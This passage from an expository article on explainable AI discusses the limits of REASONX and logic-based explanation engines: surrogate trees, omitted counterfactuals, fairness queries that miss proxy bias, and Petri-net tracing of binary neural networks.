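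A tree can have high fidelity and still not contain the answer to the user's question. Local surrogates matched the original model closely on the German credit data, but REASONX found a way to change the prediction for only 65 percent of people. State and colleagues attribute this to the artificial inputs used to train the trees. If those inputs all lie on one side of the original model's boundary, a tree can match the model on all of them and have no path to the other outcome.

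REASONX can also omit correct answers. When it minimises a distance and some features are categories or whole numbers, it returns only one combination of their values, even if others are just as close. A refused applicant might therefore see only one of several equally small changes.

### Correct answers that can still mislead

A general engine makes it easier to ask new questions. MYCIN's users had to compare two organisms themselves, but Opt-FOIL's users can write a question about two applicants as a formula, and there is already a proof that a solver can answer it efficiently. A formula also makes the definition of an explanation public, so people can dispute it. Only a person can decide whether a query is the right one to ask, even if the engine answers it perfectly. The bias query, for example, would not flag a bank that ignored gender but refused everyone from a neighbourhood where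 mostly women live. Arenas and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their definition misses many forms of unfairness.

The engine also cannot detect that it has the wrong model. For example, AllPos(1, ⊥, ⊥) is true for the surrogate "x1" but false for the original. A compiled circuit avoids this error because it is equivalent to the original.

However, compilation does not give the features meaning, so if the inputs are pixels, the minimum explanation is still a list of pixels. REASONX works only with tabular data, and State and colleagues suggest adding recognisable concepts before extending it to images. They have not yet tested whether experts or other users can express their knowledge as constraints or understand the answers.

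Even when the features are meaningful and the circuit is exact, the answers describe only how outputs depend on inputs. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) argues that engineers responsible for safety also need to see the steps of the computation. It represents a binary neural network as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. An engineer can compare the sequences of events for two inputs and trace a change in the decision to the neuron that caused it.
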